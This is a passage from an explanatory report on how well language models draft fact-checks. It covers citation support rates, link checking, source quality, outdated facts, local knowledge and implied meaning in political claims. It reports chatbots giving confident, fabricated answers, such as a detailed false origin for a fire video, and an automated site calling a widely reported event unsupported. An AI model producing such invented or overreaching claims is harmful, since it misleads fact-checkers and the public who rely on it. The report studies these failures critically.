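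More searching made the models' citations less likely to support their sentences. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from two uses of its search tools to 150, the share of its citations that supported the sentence fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that a model with more passages to draw on is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. If so, a fact-checker who supplies dozens of documents for one claim should expect more such mistakes than one who supplies five.

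These support rates are probably too low. When a passage ended with a link, the program applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link, including sentences the page may never have been meant to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on open biomedical questions, counted partial support separately. Among 4,649 citations to real papers and records, 37.4% fully supported the sentence, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it at all. The last figure was 10.6% when a second model judged the citations. Most of the faulty citations were therefore to relevant papers that supported only part of the sentence. A hurried editor could easily miss that kind of error, because the cited page looks right at first glance.

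No one has repeated the same audit on each generation of models, so the trend can't be measured precisely. The results still point clearly towards better links when models can search or are given the sources, but they don't clearly show that the cited sources support the claims more often. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which citations fully supported about half the sentences. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports a later test of research agents that found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, much the same range as Onweller and colleagues found for newer models.

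### Two published cases

In February 2026, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was checking. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, but the error rate is unknown without a total number of answers.

When asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT falsely answered that it "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024", and named a street in Tel Aviv. The outlet, date and street name make the answer look researched. The answer contained no link, so an audit of web addresses would have missed it. In another case, a Gemini model backed a false statement about King Charles with links to real pages, but these were fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

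OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. These objections limit what the trial shows about everyday chatbot use, but they matter less to whether a model can produce a detailed, false account of where a video came from.

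The other case involves Factually, a website that publishes automated fact-checks. The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury describes it in a blog post, *the future of fact checking is lies i guess*. He was looking for reports that US immigration agents had hit a pastor in Chicago with a pepper ball, a projectile filled with an irritant. The event had been widely reported. Fox News had published an article about a video of it, and a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security had posted about it on X. Yet Kingsbury found one Factually article that called the claim unsupported, and another that said no credible reporting in its materials identified such a pastor and discussed who might be promoting the story.

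According to Kingsbury, Factually uses a language model to turn a reader's question into search terms, runs up to three searches and passes the top nine pages to two language models, which write the article. In this case, the searches returned pages about other incidents and missed the reports about the pastor. The models then presented that gap as a reason to doubt the event. Both articles mentioned that they relied on the materials provided, but Kingsbury argues that many readers will miss the distinction, since the site chooses those materials.

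The pages Factually cited were real, and they may well not have mentioned a pastor. A sentence reporting that none of them documented the event could therefore pass all three counts in the table above. The error was to infer from "these nine pages do not mention it" that "the claim is not supported", which in Kim and colleagues' terms is a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. A professional might have caught the error by searching again or calling the pastor's church.

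### What checking by program can fix

Web addresses from outside the evidence set are the easiest fault to remove. The fact-checker already has a list of the documents, so a program can flag any cited address that isn't on it. An even simpler method is to have the model write only a source number and let ordinary software insert the address. With either safeguard, a non-existent link should rarely reach an editor.

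When a model searches the web itself, a program can test whether its links work. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks each address and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a website blocked automated visits or required a subscription. When the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, most were live. The model also has to act on the tool's warnings. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

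Testing whether a page supports a sentence is harder. Usually, a second model reads both and estimates how likely the page is to support the sentence, and a person reviews those with low scores. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) shows how such a test can seem better than it is. The researchers set the cut-off score to catch 90% of deliberately mismatched pairs, in which a sentence came with an unrelated passage from the same paper. The same cut-off caught only 37% of harder cases that people had labelled as unsupported. Real mistakes tend to involve a passage on the right topic, so they get higher scores. A stricter cut-off would catch more of them, but would also send more correct sentences for review.

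The test also needs the whole document. The same paper warns that reading only the opening of a source makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is, because the supporting passage is often further down. Such a tool for long government reports would have to search the full text, including the tables.

Having language models criticise a draft brings some improvement. Kim and colleagues had two models debate the errors in an explanation before a third revised it, which raised the share of error-free explanations from 20% to 30% in their small human-checked sample. The models sometimes flagged correct sentences as errors. In the Foxworthy example, one flagged the statement that the claim "suggests" he wrote the list, although the claim does suggest this. GPT-4 Turbo was also unreliable as a judge, giving the original explanations an average of at least 4.7 out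 of 5 although people had found errors in most of the ones they checked. Newer judges are probably better, but the two judging models in *OpenBioRQ* still differed on how many citations were wrong.

Even a perfect sentence-by-sentence test would miss misleading omissions. A draft on the burglary claim could cite the police statistics for the 20% fall and an official page for the date the government took office. If the draft left out the ten years of decline before that date, it would support the minister's misleading conclusion, but both sentences would still pass because the test only checks what the model wrote.

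## Missing background knowledge and the judging of evidence

An article can cite real pages that support every sentence and still rest on the wrong evidence. P4, one of the experts Sahnan and colleagues interviewed, worried that a model without a person's knowledge of the world would have difficulty identifying which documents matter. A model may lack information about what happened last month, how a law works in one country or whose figures other researchers dispute. It may also fail to detect when no web page has the answer and someone has to phone the ministry. Search engines now supply recent facts fairly well but do much less to fill the other gaps.

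### How fact-checkers judge a source

The fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study look for the original record first. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". A Polish fact-checker said his team would go to the migration authorities for migration statistics, and perhaps ask them for a statement.

The director of a Polish organisation said he asks whether a report or dataset addresses the question he is trying to answer, whether the method is sound, whether anyone has published a criticism of it, whether it covers the right period, and whether anyone has altered the data. He thought it should be possible to turn these questions into a numerical measure of quality.

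Fact-checkers also compare sources with one another as they collect them. According to Warren and colleagues, automated systems usually classify each document separately as supporting or contradicting the claim. These systems tend to use news articles and Wikipedia, partly because primary sources often come as tables, images or recordings, which are harder to process.

In the burglary example, suppose the minister's party took office in May 2023, and a search returns a ministry press release headed "Burglaries fall by 20%". Almost every word matches the claim, so a program that ranks passages by similarity, like the one Hasan and colleagues built, would probably place the release above a police spreadsheet that contains little besides offence codes and years. But the release covers the three years to March 2023, so it can't show what has happened under the new government.

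The release may still be useful as evidence for a verdict of "misleading" if the fact-checker suspects that burglaries were already falling. Its relevance depends on the argument the writer wants to make, so it cannot be judged by comparing the release with the wording of the claim. Differences in definitions and populations also make evidence hard to judge. A household survey includes burglaries that nobody reported to the police, and one region's figures may not reflect the country as a whole.

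Some newer systems judge evidence on more than similarity. In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a language model score each piece of evidence from 0 to 1 on four points: how directly it addresses the claim; how well its date, place, people and numbers match; how reliable its source is; and how much factual content it adds. This is close to the measure the Polish director had in mind. The program averages the four scores for each piece, adds up the averages on each side and provisionally picks the side with the larger total.

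Adding the scores can reward repetition. Suppose police data contradict the minister and score a perfect 1.0, while two news articles repeat her figure and score 0.6 each. Her side wins by 1.2 to 1.0, although both articles got the number from her. In a later step, the model is supposed to reject support that only quotes the claim or a rumour, but it might still accept an article that states her figure as fact.

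CoVer reached 86.0% accuracy on a collection of disputed posts from X, but a program that always answered "refuted" would score about 81%, because about 81% of the posts carry that label. On a measure that gives both labels equal weight, CoVer scored 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Facts newer than the training data

Outdated answers were a common complaint in 2025. The European Broadcasting Union had journalists from public broadcasters assess more than 3,000 answers AI assistants gave to questions about the news. A fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. One answer to the German broadcaster DW named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

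Web search has since closed much of this gap. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, three other models passed 90%, and GPT-5 reached 85.0%. Without web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

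The format made the task easier because each question came with five possible answers, which a fact-checker's questions don't. Guessing would score 20%, but the chatbots scored far higher than that without search, on events that happened after their training. They could evidently infer many answers from the options and from what they already knew. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

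Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a milder version of this problem. For ten weeks in 2026, the organisation asked leading AI models the same questions every day, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. An old figure can badly mislead a fact-checker who is checking whether something has gone up or down.

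### Local knowledge

Every chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested was least accurate in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five BBC services. The models wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned competently in it, but their searches often led to English pages that gave different details. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering the Hindi questions. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made the models more likely to use English sources.

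In an example from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. A model instead found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The site was relevant, and its figure may be a reasonable estimate, but a fact-checker would want to know how each source counted sailors before choosing between them.

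The researchers sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the model had failed to find relevant content, and in another 32.7% it had relied on a related source with different facts. Models that found a correct source almost always extracted the correct answer. This is partial evidence against P4's complaint, since it suggests that models are better at reading evidence than at finding it. But each question was about details stated outright in a particular BBC article, so the correct source was known in advance. Fact-checkers often have to decide which of several documents to rely on.

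Models also make local errors in English. In Full Fact's benchmark, several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and found that giving them examples made them less accurate. Their answers then focused on information that the government's website did not support. A team that shows a model a few published articles to teach it the house style might have the same problem.

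### Which sources the models rely on

A search engine may find many pages about a claim but none that a fact-checker would cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit released in May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos examined how often the pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity are machine-written. They asked the four systems 712 English-language questions about politics, health and the environment through the ordinary web interfaces, excluding questions specific to countries other than the US.

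The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true share may be higher, because Pangram misses some machine-written text. In tests, it wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. The audit didn't check whether the cited pages were accurate, and a machine-written page can be correct. Even so, a page that a model compiled from other pages is a secondary source, and under the IFCN's code fact-checkers should use primary sources wherever suitable ones exist.

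Government websites received a third of the engines' citations to the 25 most-cited domains. But those domains received less than a quarter of all citations, so the government sites among them accounted for only about 8% of the total. The remaining citations went to thousands of other sites, most of them cited only once or twice, and nearly all the AI-generated pages came from these sites.

One of the domains with the most AI-generated pages was Factually, the automated site that had called the report about the Chicago pastor unsupported. The engines cited 28 of its pages that Pangram had flagged as AI-generated. A chatbot can therefore cite a language model's conclusion as if it were independent evidence, and a reader who follows the link will find what looks like a fact-check.

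### Conflicting and missing evidence

When documents disagree, a model has to weigh them against one another and against what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues summarise several experiments on this, most from 2023 and 2024. Models tended to favour what they had learned in training over documents that contradicted it, and to favour text they had generated over retrieved facts. Some could detect that two documents disagreed, but then picked one arbitrarily instead of considering all the evidence. If a statistics office has revised a figure, a model might therefore use the old figure it learned in training even when the new one is in its prompt.

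More recent models still have trouble when a question itself contains an error. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of a set of news questions, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models that had scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

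Models that noticed more of the errors did not always answer more accurately. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway. The danger may be smaller in fact-checking, because the prompt presents the claim as something to test, while the questions in this experiment treated the false detail as established.

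A model also has to detect when it lacks the evidence for any answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots with prompts about false claims. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes this to developers giving the chatbots web access and making them respond to more prompts. These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions, but almost any rumour has a web page about it. A fact-checker who finds only unreliable pages can publish a verdict of "unverifiable".

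### Before and after a person has checked the claim

Full Fact's trial, published in August 2026, compared chatbots' answers before and after professional evidence became available. Its reporters asked the models each question just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. Of the 39 major errors it listed, 33 came before the fact-checks were published and six after. Some of the listed errors cover several models that made the same mistake.

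About 27 of the 33 first-round errors involve a picture or a video. For instance, several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. The trial is therefore better evidence of how well models identify images than of how well they weigh documents. The two tasks overlap, though, because people often identify footage by finding where it first appeared.

Publishing a fact-check helped models correct their errors, but not reliably. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave a correct answer after Full Fact's article appeared. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's work to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models repeated the mistake. Grok withdrew a quotation it had misattributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly claimed that he was not the mayor of New York.

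ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* documents how heavily a chatbot can rely on one small newsroom. ASL19 runs Factnameh, the only Persian-language signatory of the IFCN's code. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, X users began asking Grok whether wartime images were genuine. Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times on 28 February and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560, in 17 languages.

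Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations during those weeks. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, posts claimed that the footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. ASL19's count shows that much of what looked like Grok's knowledge of the war came from people who read Persian and had checked the footage. ASL19 looked only at replies that named Factnameh, so its figures don't measure how often Grok was right, and it acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material.

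A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without outside evidence, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight. Reasoning at length raised scores by only 0.06 on average, and web search helped some models more than others.

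When the researchers then supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. They conclude that access to the right information matters more than reasoning. But a summary of a finished fact-check contains much of the fact-checker's reasoning and often the conclusion. The high score therefore shows that models can use someone else's judgement of the evidence well, but it doesn't show that they can judge evidence themselves.

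### Giving a model AFP's working methods

If fact-checkers can write down how they judge evidence, a model may be able to follow the instructions. In October 2026, Chen, He and Li tested this idea in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to write step-by-step instructions from two public documents by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), its fact-checking stylebook and a description of its methods. Separate files cover tasks such as breaking up a claim, judging a source's credibility and checking whether two sources are independent.

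The researchers gave these files to an existing fact-checking agent, which searches for evidence, reads it and chooses a verdict. At each step, the agent picks the files it needs. The main test used 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Each claim comes with a collection of documents that contains useful evidence and many distractions. In a second test, on 199 newer claims, the agent searched the open web, restricted to pages published before each claim's release date.

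| Model | AVeriTeC: without instructions | With instructions | Open web: without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 39.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 56.4% | 62.9% |

Accuracy improved in every test, although the gain for Qwen on AVeriTeC was small enough that it could be due to chance. Giving the agent AFP's original documents raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o-mini. The rewritten instructions added another 3.6 points for both models. The original documents mix broad principles with procedures for human staff, which may explain why they helped so little.

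Most of the improvement came from better searching. One claim was that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. Without the instructions, the agent found a vaccine mandate for soldiers and rated the evidence as conflicting. With them, it searched for official statements and the legal framework, found that public health is mainly the responsibility of state and local governments, and correctly rejected the claim. The guided search supplied the kind of local knowledge that P4 thought a model would lack.

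In the writing task that Sahnan and colleagues defined, however, a person has already found the evidence, so the relevant gain is the one from guidance on assessing documents. That guidance added only 1.0 point for GPT-4o and 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini. The experiment also graded verdicts rather than explanations. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better or need them less.

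Another case concerned a remark that Amy Coney Barrett supposedly made at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. The unguided agent accepted the quotation because she had held up a blank notepad, as the story said. The guided agent looked for a transcript or video, found no source for the words and marked the claim "refuted", which matched the benchmark. A televised hearing leaves a complete record, so the remark's absence from it is evidence against the quotation, unlike the absence of reports in Factually's check on the Chicago pastor. A model can't tell these situations apart without background knowledge of the kind of record an event normally leaves.

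The instructions also caused at least one mistake. One claim from 2020 was that 52% of Nigerians lived in urban areas. The unguided agent found an estimate of 53.52% for 2022, considered it close enough and judged the claim supported, which matched the benchmark's label. The guided agent required statistics for 2020, found only a presidential speech that gave the figure without data, and answered that it didn't have enough evidence. Checking the date was good practice, but urban shares usually change slowly, so the later estimate makes 52% plausible. For a figure such as monthly inflation, an estimate from two years later would be useless. The agent needs knowledge of the subject to judge how much a gap matters, and a general instruction to check dates doesn't provide it.

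The guidelines address P4's complaint best when a model needs a better search or a reminder to look for the original record. They help less when the model can't access the evidence. Some evidence is online but closed to AI companies. The BBC restricts automated access, and Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of answers to questions drawn from BBC reports. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

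Some evidence exists only in paper records or an official's memory. Chen and colleagues left out the parts of AFP's guidelines that only a human can follow, and AVeriTeC's document collections include the supporting evidence by design. Their agent can answer "not enough information", but the experiment did not test whether it can tell a fact-checker to search again, request records or call a government statistician.

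## What was said and what was meant

Before fact-checkers can test a claim against evidence, they have to work out what it means. P3, an expert interviewed by Sahnan and colleagues, doubted that a model could do this because he expected it to miss what a speaker implied. That could happen because the model cannot infer the implied meaning even from the whole speech, or because the software around it passes on only one sentence.

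### Implicature and presupposition

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people convey more than they say. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he argued that listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. If the literal words seem to fall short, listeners look for a further meaning that would make sense of the remark. Grice called this meaning an implicature.

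Suppose an interviewer asks a minister whether her government has made the country safer, and she replies that burglaries have fallen by 20% since her party took office. The figure answers the question only if the government had something to do with the fall. Listeners assume that she is answering the question, so they conclude that her party brought burglaries down. She could add "though I'm not claiming the credit" without contradicting herself, because she never claimed it in words. A politician can therefore disown an implicature like this one if a fact-checker asks about it.

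A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "John stopped smoking" presupposes that John used to smoke, and so does "John hasn't stopped smoking". Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle (2025), in *They want to pretend not to understand*, quote an Italian politician who opposed a new government led by Mario Monti and warned against "another government that is a slave to the banks". The word "another" presupposes that Italy has already had such a government, and the whole remark implies that Monti led it. Behavioural experiments suggest that people process presupposed content faster and less critically than direct assertions.

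### One true sentence, four readings

Suppose the minister's party took office in May 2023. Police figures show that burglaries have fallen 20% since then, a household survey shows a similar fall, and burglaries had already been falling at the same pace for a decade. Her sentence has at least four likely readings.

| Reading | Evidence needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Police have recorded 20% fewer burglaries | Police figures for both dates, counted in the same way | True |
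| 20% fewer burglaries took place, including unreported ones | A household survey covering the same period | True |
| The government caused the fall | The earlier trend, and research on what changed burglary rates | Unsupported |
| Burglaries are falling faster than under the last government | The rate of decline before and after May 2023 | False |

The first two readings arise because the word "burglaries" is ambiguous. The other two are implicatures, suggested rather than stated, and a verdict of "misleading" depends on at least one of them. The article has to specify which, or readers will see an accurate figure labeled misleading with no reason given.

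The weight each reading deserves depends on the context. If the minister was replying to an opponent who said burglaries were rising, the literal reading is a full answer and "true" may be a fair verdict. If she had just said "our new patrols are working", listeners would almost certainly take the causal reading.

Some automated fact-checkers check only the literal meaning of a claim. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) describes systems that translate a claim into logical formulas and accept it if it follows from trusted premises. The minister's sentence follows from the police figures, so it would pass. The paper defines misleading content as factually correct content that implies something false or unsupported, and a valid proof of the literal words cannot rule out such an implication.

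A model writing a verdict explanation has an easier job, because the fact-checker has already supplied the verdict. The label "misleading" is a strong hint that the claim implies something the evidence doesn't support. But the model still has to work out what the claim implies, and it may no longer have the context it needs.

### When someone cuts the claim out of a speech

Context can be lost before the model starts work, when someone copies a sentence out of a speech or post. QRAFT, the system that Sahnan and colleagues built, has no separate input for the text around the claim, so it receives the minister's interview only if a transcript is among the evidence documents.

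Paci and colleagues tested how much of the preceding text people need to understand what a sentence implies. They showed nine linguists a total of 126 sentences from Italian political speeches, each with an explanation of what it implied or presupposed. The linguists could reveal up to five preceding sentences, one at a time, until the explanation made sense. Judging by their answers, four preceding sentences are enough for about 88% of such passages. The researchers had chosen parliamentary and rally speeches because their implied meaning rarely depends on anything outside the text. A social media post that responds to a picture or another post may need much more context.

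Computer scientists have tried to solve this problem by rewriting claims so that they make sense on their own. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, built a system that picks the central sentences of a document and adds the context each one needs. It was more accurate than earlier methods at extracting claims worth checking, and it made evidence easier to find. *Molecular Facts* (2024) proposes adding enough context to settle what the claim means and as little as possible beyond that.

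Leaving too much context out of a claim can reverse the verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim that John Smith supports government regulations. If the original sentence concerned only one policy area, a system might find evidence that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. The paper argues that people judge subjectively and inconsistently whether a claim has enough context, and proposes instead measuring how the claim's wording affects the system's verdict.

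These methods mainly preserve the literal meaning. A rewritten version of the minister's claim might read: "Police recorded 20% fewer burglaries last year than in the year before her party took office in May 2023." That sentence is clear and easy to check, but it leaves out the interviewer's question, which was the best evidence that she was claiming credit.

### When a model reduces the evidence to notes

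QRAFT's planning agent reduces each document to a few bullet points selected as relevant to the claim and the verdict. The writing agent then drafts the article from these notes instead of the documents. Sahnan and colleagues acknowledge that this may lose context, particularly when a complex claim depends on information only indirectly related to it. They relied on the model to keep what mattered and did not measure how often it failed to do so.

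Suppose a police report gives the 20% fall on page 3 and has a table on page 40 showing that burglaries have declined since 2013. The planning agent will probably include the page 3 figure in the notes because it closely matches the claim, but may leave out the table because it doesn't mention the minister's party or its time in office. The writing agent would then have to explain a verdict of "misleading" without the fact that justifies it, and a model in that situation may invent an argument.

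Taking notes still seems to help on average. When the researchers removed this step from the version of QRAFT without an editing stage, most of its automatic scores fell slightly. FactScore, for example, fell from 0.81 to 0.80. FactScore measures how many of an article's statements the expert-written articles support, so leaving out a caveat doesn't lower a draft's score.

A second model that reviewed the notes might not notice the gap either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether language models could tell flawed AI-written clinical notes from clean versions of the same notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge setups scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The best setup reached 0.69 when a fact was missing entirely, but only 0.53 when the original had stated the fact twice and one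 mention remained.

Clinical notes differ from fact-checking notes, but both summarize a longer record. A reviewing model would therefore probably catch an invented burglary figure more often than the omission of a decade of decline.

### When a conditional finding becomes a general fact

The experts who read machine-written drafts for Sahnan and colleagues also noticed that the drafts sometimes presented information from a source as fact when it might be true only in a specific context. Suppose a study finds that burglaries fell by 20% in towns that introduced both night patrols and better street lighting. The sentence "night patrols cut burglaries by 20%" would omit the lighting and apply the result to every town. The experts' comments don't show whether a model dropped such conditions while taking notes or while writing.

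Models also drop qualifications when they choose verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%, although "conflicting" was one of the available verdicts.

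Xu then tested four newer models on 150 claims that annotators had labelled as conflicting or cherry-picked in AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real fact-checks. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail, told the models not to pick a side in such cases and gave three examples. The models still chose one side for 21% to 48% of the claims.

When Xu asked about the evidence separately, in a fresh conversation, two of the models described it as two-sided for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side. These models could evidently identify many of the qualifications, but their verdicts did not reflect them. A fact-checker could therefore ask for the limits of each finding before asking for the draft, although many of the errors remained when Xu had models break the problem into steps.

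### Detecting what a true claim leaves out

PolitiFact rates a claim "true" only if it is accurate and complete. Accurate claims that lack context get "mostly true" or "half true". *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) presents TRACER, a system built to detect such half-truths.

TRACER first separates the evidence the claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out. It then infers the conclusion the claim suggests and lists the assumptions that conclusion depends on. For the burglary claim, the conclusion is that the government caused the fall, and one assumption is that burglaries were not already falling. TRACER checks whether the conclusion would still hold if that assumption were wrong. It wouldn't, so the system searches the omitted evidence for facts about the earlier trend.

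The researchers tested TRACER on 2,000 PolitiFact claims from 2020 to 2025, 406 of which they classed as half-true. Adding TRACER to a model that reasoned step by step raised the share of half-truths it found from 64% to 79%. However, just under half of the claims it labelled half-true belonged in that category. At those rates, TRACER helped the model find about 63 more half-truths but raised the number of false alarms by about 25, to roughly 340.

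One of the paper's examples is easier than many real cases. In it, an imaginary politician says that unemployment is at a 50-year low, "demonstrating that our economic policies are working". TRACER doesn't have to infer that conclusion, because the politician states it.

### How well models grasp implied meaning

Models do well on many standard tests of implicature. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), GPT-4o chose the same meaning as most people did in 86.67% of cases, compared with 73.33% for GPT-4 and 33.33% for GPT-3.5. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o surpassed human scores when the prompt explained theories such as Grice's. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) reviews earlier research and also finds human-level results for GPT-4 on implicatures, but much less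 research on presuppositions.

Real political speech is harder. Paci and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly used artificial sentences, so they tested four models on passages from Italian speeches, each shown with the four sentences before it. The models had to choose the correct explanation of the implied content from four options. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 70% correct. The researchers estimated that a perfect reader could reach 91% with that much context. A program that chose the option whose wording was closest to the passage would have scored 64%.

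GPT-4o-mini did worse when it had to explain the implied meaning in its own words. Expert linguists judged 21% of its explanations fully correct with a plain prompt, and 27% when the prompt included detailed instructions adapted from the human annotators' guidelines. About a third were completely wrong even with the instructions. Since QRAFT also used GPT-4o-mini for planning and writing, this result supports P3's doubts about the kind of draft the fact-checkers reviewed, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

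*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a narrower problem in some larger models when it tested how models interpret sentences with "if". Suppose a candidate says, "If you vote for us, your taxes won't rise." Many listeners will infer that taxes will rise if the other side wins, although the candidate didn't say so. Models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept closely to the logical meaning of "if" and failed where people relied on context. Other models read "if" as "only if" everywhere, which would add implications the speaker never intended.

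The newest models named in that study came out in autumn 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The scores from all these tests are therefore a better guide to which kinds of implied meaning are difficult than to how often a model would fail today.

One fact-checker complained to Bozkurt and colleagues that AI developed in one part of the world misreads questions from elsewhere. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) offers some support for this. It found significant weaknesses in models' fact-checking in underrepresented languages, and it cautions that tests limited to English political claims may make models look more reliable than they are. Its results concern verdicts, though, so they don't show how many of the errors came from misunderstanding what a speaker meant.

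### Is the model or the pipeline at fault?

The best reply to P3 is that capable models can often recover an implied meaning if they have the text around the claim. On this view, many drafts are bad because the pipeline gives the model too little context. GPT-4o did about as well as people on implicature when it had the same context, which supports this view. The limitation Sahnan and colleagues acknowledge also points to the pipeline, because a writing agent can't use a caveat that is missing from its notes.

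Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, hired annotators to break PolitiFact claims into yes-or-no questions. One claim, from a Facebook post, was that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order on electric vehicles. A literal question is whether she bought the stock that day, and an implied one is whether the purchase was insider trading.

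The researchers then trained a model to write such questions. Given the claim and basic details such as the speaker and date, it produced 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it also had the fact-checker's explanation of the verdict, those figures rose to 95% and 50%. But the explanation sometimes stated the implication directly. In the Pelosi case, the fact-checker had written that the post implied she had sought to profit from inside information.

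The experiment with PolitiFact summaries from the last section has a similar weakness. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that each summary the models received ended with the official verdict.

Other results point to problems in the models themselves. Paci and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini enough context for most passages, but it still often misread them. Xu's models had all the evidence and detected many of the conflicts, but didn't act on them. Better input alone would not fix either problem.

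Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model the same claims with and without the surrounding speech, and with full documents or only notes. Fact-checkers could then grade whether each draft identified the right implied meaning. Sahnan and colleagues removed the note-taking step but compared the results only on automatic measures. For now, the pipeline is a plausible cause of some failures with capable models, while small models clearly have their own difficulties.

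### People disagree about meaning too

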